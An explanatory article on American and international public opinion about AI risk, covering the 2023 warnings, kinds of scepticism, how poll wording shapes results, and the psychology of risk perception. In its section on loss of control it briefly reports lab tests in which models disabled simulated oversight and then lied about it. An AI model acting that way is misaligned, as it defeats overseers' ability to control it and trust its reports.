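# Public opinion about AI risk: how it forms, divides and is dismissed as alarmism

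## What counts as AI risk, scepticism and polarisation

Public opinion about AI risk is what people believe, feel and want done about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause. These harms range from fraud and job loss to human extinction. AI risk became a widely discussed subject after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in most surveys since then a majority has reported some worry. People on all sides use the words "risk", "sceptic" and "polarised", but often mean different things by them.

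### Kinds of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an agreed international account of AI risk. More than 100 independent experts produced it, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and groups the risks by cause. Malicious use is deliberate harm done with AI, such as scams, blackmail, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from invented facts to loss of control. Systemic risks come from wide use, even if every system works as designed, and include people losing their jobs or the habit of thinking problems through.

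Public debate more often uses the terms present harms, misuse, loss of control and extinction. These describe different aspects of a harm, so they don't form a single scale. "Present" describes when a harm happens, "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it happens, and "extinction" describes how bad it gets. A scam with a cloned voice is both misuse and a present harm. Extinction could in principle follow from a loss of control, or from a pathogen that someone designed with AI's help. A person can consistently fear misuse a great deal and extinction not at all.

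The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine oversight and a propensity to use it, either because someone directs them to or because they are "misaligned", which means that their behaviour conflicts with what developers or users intended. People would also have to deploy them where they have the access to do damage. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about it. According to the report, the systems of the time could not cause a real loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025 and does not cover the models and incidents of 2026. The report also describes a disagreement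 among specialists about extinction. Some find it plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

The evidence also differs in kind. Police files and company accounts document fraud. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the case for catastrophic risk rests mainly on capability tests and expert judgement, with little real-world exposure to draw on.

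"Existential risk" usually means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that researchers who study bias and discrimination also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community. Two experts can therefore both affirm "existential risk from AI" and mean unrelated things.

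### The warnings of 2023

Worries about losing control of machines go back to the founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. These worries reached a mass audience in spring 2023 through two short texts.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter was broader than its reputation suggests. Its rhetorical questions cover propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. The first work in its notes is a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who are known for criticising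 the industry's claims rather than for warning of extinction.

A week later, Hendrix (2023), in *AI researchers executives call for pause on training new systems*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. They included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The institute's page has since shown 31,810 signatures.

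For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month AI pause what they meant by signing. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. Almost none of the respondents had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted development to slow down, and they hoped to give cautious companies some cover or to get the attention of regulators and the public. These 37 volunteers cannot represent all of the roughly 30,000 signatories, but their answers show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean predicting catastrophe.

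Researchers who work on the harms of AI also criticised the letter. According to Bristow and colleagues, these critics thought it gave speculative dangers priority over damage the industry was already doing. Press coverage then deepened the division between two camps, "AI ethics" for present harms and "AI safety" for extinction. Bristow and colleagues call this a false binary, since both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same regulations. They do find one underlying difference, which is how likely each side thinks an AI system is to escape human control.

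The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. In one sentence, it calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and to show them how many others shared those concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed as signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to address immediate risks and the risk of extinction together.

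The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy. That probably helped it attract such signatories, but it left readers to supply their own. In *VET*, an analysis of how people talk about AI, Morris (2026) suggests that some signatories meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

### Three people called "AI sceptic"

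Gary Marcus, one of the best-known AI sceptics in the United States, signed the pause letter. His scepticism is consistent with signing it because "AI sceptic" can describe at least three different kinds of people.

A capability sceptic doubts that AI can do, or will soon do, what its makers say. Marcus, for example, holds that the present way of building generative AI will not succeed, and he warns about the harm that unreliable systems do in the meantime. In Tech Policy Press' *The AI safety debate needs AI skeptics*, an artist describes AI as "fragile, not robust" and nowhere near outsmarting humanity as a whole. The claims that sceptics doubt have changed since then. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three now in dispute: that AI will within a few years automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly yield systems far beyond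 the most capable humans, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept that AI already solves hard research problems and still doubt all three, since each is partly a claim about speed.

A risk sceptic doubts that AI, however capable, threatens catastrophe. *AI skepticism*, an entry on the EA Forum, where many people take the danger seriously, similarly defines the term as doubt about the arguments for catastrophic or existential risk. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), by a computer scientist convinced of the danger, uses a more loaded definition, describing risk sceptics as people who dismiss or doubt the consensus of the AI safety community. People mostly join that community because they are worried, so the definition favours their side. The paper's list of objections is more useful. Some, such as "too far" and "superintelligence is impossible",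 use doubts about capability to argue against the risk. Others, such as the claims that people can always switch the machine off or that a superintelligent system would be benevolent, don't require any doubt about capability. People can also reject predictions of catastrophe and still support precautions. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom just below the headline of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

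AI-averse people dislike AI or refuse to use it, however powerful it is. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* describes how AI became for many people a symbol of an over-powerful technology industry, and how those who admitted to using it, especially in creative work, were intensely criticised.

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, divided AI's critics into those who think that it "is fake and sucks" and those who think that it is real and dangerous. Benjamin Riley, a self-described sceptic, replied in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* with a map of about eight groups, hardly any of which fit the first description. The cognitive scientists on it doubt that larger language models will lead to human-level AI, but many think that other methods could. Teachers worry about AI because it works well enough to do pupils'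 thinking for them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor like the technology and want people to worry less about doom. Riley presents the map only as his own impression, but it shows that a capability sceptic and a risk sceptic can be opponents: one thinks AI is too weak to deserve its reputation, while the other may think it is powerful and manageable.

### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

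Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts such positions using a framework called VET, which stands for valence (whether a speaker sees AI as good or bad), effectiveness (how well AI works) and trajectory (how fast things will change). Trajectory has three parts, because AI can improve quickly while people adopt it slowly, and its effects on society can lag behind both. Four combinations of these views dominate the American media. The example sentences in the table's last column are made up.

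| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | A typical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | "Within ten years AI will cure most diseases and make work optional." |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | "We are about to build something smarter than us, and it will kill us." |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | "It's autocomplete, and they are wrecking the climate to sell it." |
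| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | "AI will matter the way electricity did, over several decades." |

Hype and doom differ only on whether the outcome is good, so the same person can appear under both. The categories therefore suit statements better than people. For example, Morris classifies essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as hype, but both men also signed the extinction statement.

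Only two of the three kinds of scepticism match axes of the grid. Aversion concerns valence, and capability scepticism concerns effectiveness and technical trajectory. Risk scepticism appears in denial, normalcy and hype, although enthusiasts are rarely called sceptics.

Morris argues that all four narratives are exaggerated. Her case against denial is strong, since AI systems now write much of the code at several technology companies and have solved longstanding problems in mathematics. She also sees a conflict between claiming that AI is useless and claiming that it is spreading too fast. This seems less convincing, because a hiring program that works badly does its harm when many firms adopt it. She answers the normalcy narrative by pointing to AI that speeds up AI research. Her treatment of doom is weaker, because she describes extinction as extremely unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

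### What a survey can measure

VET classifies what people publish, while *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) used a survey to sort American adults into four groups: "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 percent), "Extreme Alarm" (29.1), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6). The study uses "sceptic" in yet another sense, for people who are moderately worried and highly distrustful. The "AI Ambivalent" group is the least concerned.

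Those shares come from a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Random selection lets a pollster calculate the margin of error, which is how far a result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95 percent level. With an answer near 50 percent, the margin is 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and 6 for a subgroup of 250, so small gaps between subgroups are often indistinguishable from chance. The margin does not include errors caused by badly worded questions. Pollsters use weighting to correct a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. If graduates are 50 percent of respondents but 35 percent of adults, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. Weighting corrects only the imbalances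 that the pollster knows about. If people who find AI interesting are more likely to respond, weighting by education will not remove the distortion. Many online polls recruit volunteers and rely entirely on weighting to make the sample representative, so the accuracy of their stated margins depends on whether the weighting succeeded.

### Three meanings of polarisation

The word "polarisation", used on its own, is clearest when it refers to groups moving apart. Suppose a pollster asks people to rate their support for strict AI regulation from 0 to 10, and the average in both main parties is 5. If one party's average falls to 3 and the other's rises to 7, the groups have moved apart. If people in both parties move from the middle to 0 and 10 while each party's average stays at 5, opinions have become more extreme, but the parties are no further apart. If nobody's rating changes but members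 of each party come to despise the other, political scientists call this affective polarisation.

Groups can move apart without anyone changing their mind about AI. Suppose half the country favours strict rules throughout. If supporters and opponents start out evenly spread across the parties and end up in one party each, the gap between the parties becomes as wide as possible. Bristow and colleagues discuss a related process, ideological sorting, in which opinions divide into mutually exclusive camps. They argue that sorting worsens conflict, partly because it removes the people who surprise their own side by agreeing with the other. In September 2024, they still found people on both the left and the right who took uncontrollable AI seriously, and people on both sides who did not.

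Morris's complaint that talk about AI has become polarised is about exaggerated positions in the media, which is closest to the second meaning. It implies nothing about a gap between Republicans and Democrats. Pollsters have to compare party averages over time to find such a gap, and those averages don't show how many people hold extreme views or how the two sides feel about each other.

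## How many people are worried, and how question wording changes the answer

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) quotes the question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, so its respondents did not sign up to answer polls.

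Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that act without step-by-step instructions. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

The poll followed several weeks of public warnings, including calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down, so part of the concern may be a reaction to the news. But general views of AI had hardly changed since March, when 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent expected more good than harm. In September, the shares were 53 and 34 percent.

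Other pollsters surveyed Americans at about the same time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly recruited panel. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

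The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate. The newspaper rounds the total of 63 percent to "about two-thirds". Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, goes further, but Public First asked people to rate a risk, and someone who rates it as moderate isn't necessarily terrified.

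The most recent comparison, published by Roser on 16 November, covers five surveys with random samples, the latest from October. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Question wording therefore changes the size of the majority but not the direction of opinion.

### "Concerned" and "likely"

When a poll commissioned by The Argument, an American online magazine, asked about likelihood instead, the share was 27 percent. The two polls' answers commit people to different things, so the gap doesn't mean that one poll must be wrong or that opinion shifted sharply between them.

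Someone who is "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival thinks the danger is possible and finds that troubling, but might put the chance at 2 percent. Homeowners similarly insure against fire because they would lose too much if the house burned down, even though they don't expect it to. "Likely" ordinarily means more probable than not, so a person who sees a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, an extraordinary danger by any normal standard, should answer that it is unlikely.

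The two figures also suggest that the largest group of Americans may be those who worry about a catastrophe they don't expect. If the same 100 people had answered both questions, with 73 concerned and 27 calling the outcome likely, at least 46 would have been concerned without calling it likely. Different people answered the two polls, so 46 percent is only an illustration. Still, it is a mistake to quote the 73 percent as proof that the public expects extinction, or the 27 percent as proof that everyone else has dismissed it.

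A third kind of question asks how high the risk is. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, again from a randomly recruited panel. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, close to the 38 percent who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and the 37 percent who told Public First that the risk was significant or that destruction was almost certain. Perhaps a third of Americans, or slightly more, regard extinction as a serious danger. Most of the difference between the headlines comes from whether the pollster also counts milder answers such as "somewhat" and "moderate". The agreement could be partly luck, since some respondents may take "high risk" to mean a high chance and others to mean high stakes.

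It is harder to tell whether the 17 percent who said "almost certain" really believe that AI will destroy humanity. Extreme answers in online polls need particular care because volunteers who join for small rewards sometimes click through without reading the questions. Roser mentions a poll of such volunteers in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the share was 3 percent.

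Asking people for a number avoids vague words such as "likely" and "significant", but the answers can still be hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this method with 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, and the average was 50.5 percent. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so the figures do not measure public opinion. They also had limited confidence in their numbers, with an average of 2.72 on a scale from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("completely confident"). Some people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and a survey that records only the number cannot separate them from people who believe the odds are even.

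The same audience was far more decided about whether the risk should be a global priority, and the median answer was "strongly agree". The question used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and agreeing with it commits a person to less than it seems to. Someone can agree whether they put the probability of extinction at 50 percent or 1 percent, or have no probability in mind. Agreeing is also easy because nobody has to say which other priority should give way.

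### Middle answers and "not sure"

Many people have mixed feelings about AI, but polls differ in whether they offer a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 37 percent chose "equally concerned and excited" from three possible answers. In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offered 1,330 adults both a middle answer and "not sure". Quinnipiac and ABC News reported no middle category.

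| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive | In between | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% | 1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Positive or negative view of AI | 42% | 17% | 32% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | – | 13% |
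| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | – | about 1% |

Worried people outnumber enthusiasts by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by less than one and a half to one in the ABC News poll. Pew's middle answer can't account for all of the difference, because the questions also differ in other ways, but it seems to draw more people away from the positive side than from the negative one. Many Americans will say AI is good for society if the only alternative is "bad", but few of them are simply excited about it.

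Answers also depend on what the question is about. Pew's 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which for most people means chatbots and search results. *AI ANXIETY* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that when CNN asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence, nearly nine in ten were more concerned.

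It is less obvious how people with no opinion answer. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and offered "not sure" as an answer. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace", 2 percent "too slowly" and 16 percent "not sure". The Associated Press and NORC reported no "not sure" share in September. If the unsure had divided in the same way as everyone else, "too fast" would have risen to 75 percent in that survey, because 63 is 75 percent of the 84 who gave Pew an opinion. It was 64 percent, while "about right" was 8 points higher than in Pew's survey and "too slow" was 6 points higher. It looks as though people without a view mostly choose an answer that isn't a complaint about the pace. This is only a plausible reading, because seven months and a great deal of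 news separate the two surveys. An experiment that offered "not sure" to a random half of the sample could test this explanation.

Online surveys can also hide uncertainty. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said that AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 22 percent said that they were not. Nobody was recorded as undecided, although few respondents can know much about these companies. In the Annenberg survey, by contrast, 23 percent of people who did not use AI were unsure of their view of it, compared with 5 percent of heavy users. Leaving out "not sure" therefore changes the recorded opinions of some groups more than others.

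Lists of words produce still lower figures. In spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. "Cautious" drew 54 percent, "concerned" 47 percent and "skeptical" 38 percent. A smaller share therefore chose "concerned" about AI in general than told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, so the two polls do not measure a fixed quantity of concern. People choosing from a list pick the few words that come closest, while most people asked directly how concerned they are about something terrible will say at least "somewhat".

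### Agreement bias and forced choices

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on whether chatbots share the habit, cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10 percent. This bias could have affected an Ipsos poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, in which 63 percent of Americans agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." If ten points of that came from the habit of agreeing, nervous people would still be a narrow majority, at 53 percent.

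Pollsters can measure the bias toward agreeing by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 63 percent of one half agree that AI makes them nervous, and 47 percent of the other half agree that it does not. The two shares total 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given. Quinnipiac's question about survival avoids this form of the problem because respondents don't have to agree or disagree. But the wording "How concerned are you" suggests that there is something to be concerned about, which may raise the share who say they are concerned by a few points.

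Forced-choice questions have a different weakness. They hide people who hold both views. Quinnipiac's 33 percent includes only people who were more concerned about autonomous agents than about human misuse, not everyone who fears autonomous agents. When CBS News asked about AI acting on its own to harm people, without making respondents choose between fears, most said they worried about it.

Answers about job loss show the same effect. ABC News asked about each risk separately, and 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Only hacking of secure computer systems ranked higher, at 73 percent. 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. An earlier Politico poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, asked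 people for their biggest concern. Only 21 percent named job loss, fewer than the 29 percent who named higher electricity costs. Asking people to choose one concern shows which worry comes first, which is usually closer to what a politician needs to know, but separate ratings show how widespread each worry is.

When people must choose between policies, their answers depend on the downsides they see in each option. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI when the question mentioned no downside, and 86 percent supported safety standards that might slow development. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between safety and staying at the forefront of innovation, 81 percent chose safety and 14 percent chose innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten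 Human Survival* (2026). When people had four options for the pace of development, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47 percent preferred to slow down.

In the same month, Public First found support for a pause 18 points higher than Quinnipiac did. It asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce risks because AI is "good enough", and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People preferred the pause by 48 to 31 percent. The gap between the polls is probably due in large part to Public First not offering slower development as an option, so people who wanted that but not a halt had no answer that fit their view.

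A fair forced-choice question gives the best reason for each side. A Fox News poll in December 2025 came fairly close. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that would manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. An Axios and Harris survey of 2,123 adults in May 2025 was less balanced. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 percent wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Few people would oppose getting it right, so the wording makes going slowly seem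 to have no downside.

### Polls that advocacy groups pay for

The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, regularly commissions polls, as does the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points.

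A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the topics, the wording, the order of the questions and which answers to publicise. The Bryson Gillette report, for instance, covers the benefits and risks of advanced AI, along with timelines and probabilities, before how to govern its development. If respondents met the topics in that order, they had already spent part of the interview thinking about what could go wrong when they were asked about governance. The stated margin of error does not account for this kind of influence.

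These polls are still worth reading, but it matters more than usual to check the exact questions and compare the results with those of pollsters who have no policy to promote. Quinnipiac, Fox News and the Associated Press, polling independently of the advocates, also found large majorities for caution. The advocates' detailed figures deserve more suspicion, particularly the share of people who support a specific law after reading a description written by its supporters. The same caution applies to polls that AI companies commission.

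### Age, sex, income and country

Young Americans are more negative about AI than older ones on most general questions. In the ABC News poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 said that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In Annenberg's survey from February and March, 53 percent of people aged 18 to 29 had a negative view of AI, compared with 32 percent of those over 64. These groups were small, at 222 and 290 people, but a 21-point gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

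Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about the pace of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But YouGov (2026) had found at the start of June that 28 percent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. In the Axios and Harris survey of May 2025, as reported by AURN News, 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z. Younger people may have changed their minds over the summer, or the results may differ because the pollsters find their respondents in different ways.

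Worry about jobs is a likely reason for young people's pessimism about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. People aged 45 to 59 were even more pessimistic, at 84 percent. But the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. Young people have become much more worried about work, but the two polls differ on whether they are the most worried age group.

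Many people who use AI still worry about it. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. In the Annenberg survey, 34 percent of heavy users were negative about AI, compared with 46 percent of non-users. Light users were as negative as non-users.

Differences between men and women are smaller in most of these polls, or at least pollsters emphasize them less. Fox News found that women were among the groups most in favor of careful development, though majorities of every group favored it. Income seems to matter little. In the ABC News poll, majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and similar majorities across income levels saw a high risk of greater economic inequality.

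The largest differences are between countries, and Americans are among the most worried. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, with similar shares in Italy and Greece, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Low concern does not necessarily mean enthusiasm, since the most common answer internationally was equal concern and excitement.

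Comparisons between countries assume that people everywhere use the answer options in the same way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with a questionnaire written for more than one country, asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from 1 ("Always an opportunity") to 7 ("Always a risk"). Few people think AI is always one or the other, so many will choose a number near the middle. If people in one country are more willing to pick the ends of the scale than people in another, the national results will differ even where opinions don't. A gap as wide as the one between the United States and South Korea probably reflects a real difference in opinion, but a gap of a few points may not.

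## How people judge a risk they cannot assess themselves

Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By this definition, a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is as large a risk as the certainty of 10 deaths. Few people judge even familiar dangers this way. They can't judge an AI catastrophe this way, because specialists disagree about whether one could happen at all. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous must have judged the risk differently.

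Psychologists have studied several steps in how people judge a risk they cannot assess themselves. People consider what kind of danger they face, draw on their feelings about the technology, and decide whom to believe. They also hear how others are reacting, in conversation and in the news, and may change their minds. These steps overlap, and the feeling often comes first.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

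In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) argued that well-intended policies may fail if regulators don't understand how people think about hazards. He helped develop the psychometric approach, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on scales, such as how new or how deadly each one is, and then look for ratings that rise and fall together. In the classic studies, most of the ratings fell into two groups. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that seem new and poorly understood, and whose harm may appear only later.

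Nuclear power is the standard example of a hazard that scores high on both. In an early comparison of 30 hazards, people rated it at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic. Across the 30 hazards, ratings of dread and deadliness almost perfectly predicted how risky people thought each one was.

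People have usually judged vaccines to be low in risk. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* describes early research in which people rated vaccinations low in risk and high in benefit, and nuclear power the reverse. New vaccines are harder to place. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine ratings normally used to study perceived risk did not always fall into the usual two groups.

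Researchers often assume that people perceive the risks of AI much like those of nuclear power. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, for example, starts from the premise that AI is typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but does not measure this. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of AI and about a thousand other sources of risk, including nuclear energy and vaccination. Their analysis of the whole set suggests that a two-dimensional map of risk perception is too simple. One dimension, which resembles dread, had a correlation of 0.82 with judged risk. The second explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and unfamiliarity were at least as closely related to the dread dimension as to the second.

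*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a British survey in which participants felt powerless over AI's development and thought that governments and companies were driving it. The third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction presumably also regard AI as potentially catastrophic. So people probably see AI as a whole as closer to nuclear power than to long-established vaccines. But "AI" covers many things, and someone who dreads AI escaping human control may find a translation app neither frightening nor strange. Many people also use chatbots every day, whereas few have direct experience of a nuclear reactor.

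### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Among technologies in use, high risk tends to go with high benefit, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people tend to think that a technology with large benefits has small risks, and that a risky one does little good.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use a mental short cut to judge a technology's risks and benefits. They consult affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad, instead of working through the evidence. If they like the technology, its risk seems low and its benefit high.

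Finucane and colleagues tested the idea by asking 213 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated it again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits.

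In a second experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 hazards, and about half of the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, the inverse link between their risk and benefit ratings should be stronger under time pressure. The link was stronger, with an average correlation of −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others.

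The effect is far from universal. The texts changed the intended rating in only half the attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent. The participants were students, and Finucane and colleagues acknowledge that some may have reasoned their way to their answers. Someone could sensibly infer, for example, that a well-supervised industry is also useful. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) later found that the link holds whether people judge risk and benefit together or separately, though its strength varies with their tendency to reflect on a first intuition.

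If the shortcut applies to AI, disliking AI and fearing it are not independent. Someone who dislikes AI because it floods the internet with bad pictures may come to think it more dangerous in unrelated ways, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot may find talk of catastrophe less plausible. Either can happen without the person considering any argument about loss of control.

Research on AI partly fits this account. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to judge statements about what AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Average risk and benefit ratings together accounted for 96 percent of the differences in value between the statements, and benefit mattered more than risk. Expected likelihood had no significant relation to value. The 96 percent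 figure describes averages across statements, so individual opinions may be harder to predict. People also gave all their ratings of a statement together, so a general feeling about it could have shaped every rating.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that the public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit when judging AI overall, while academic AI experts give it about a third as much. Experts and laypeople could therefore agree on every risk and benefit and still disagree about whether AI is worth having.

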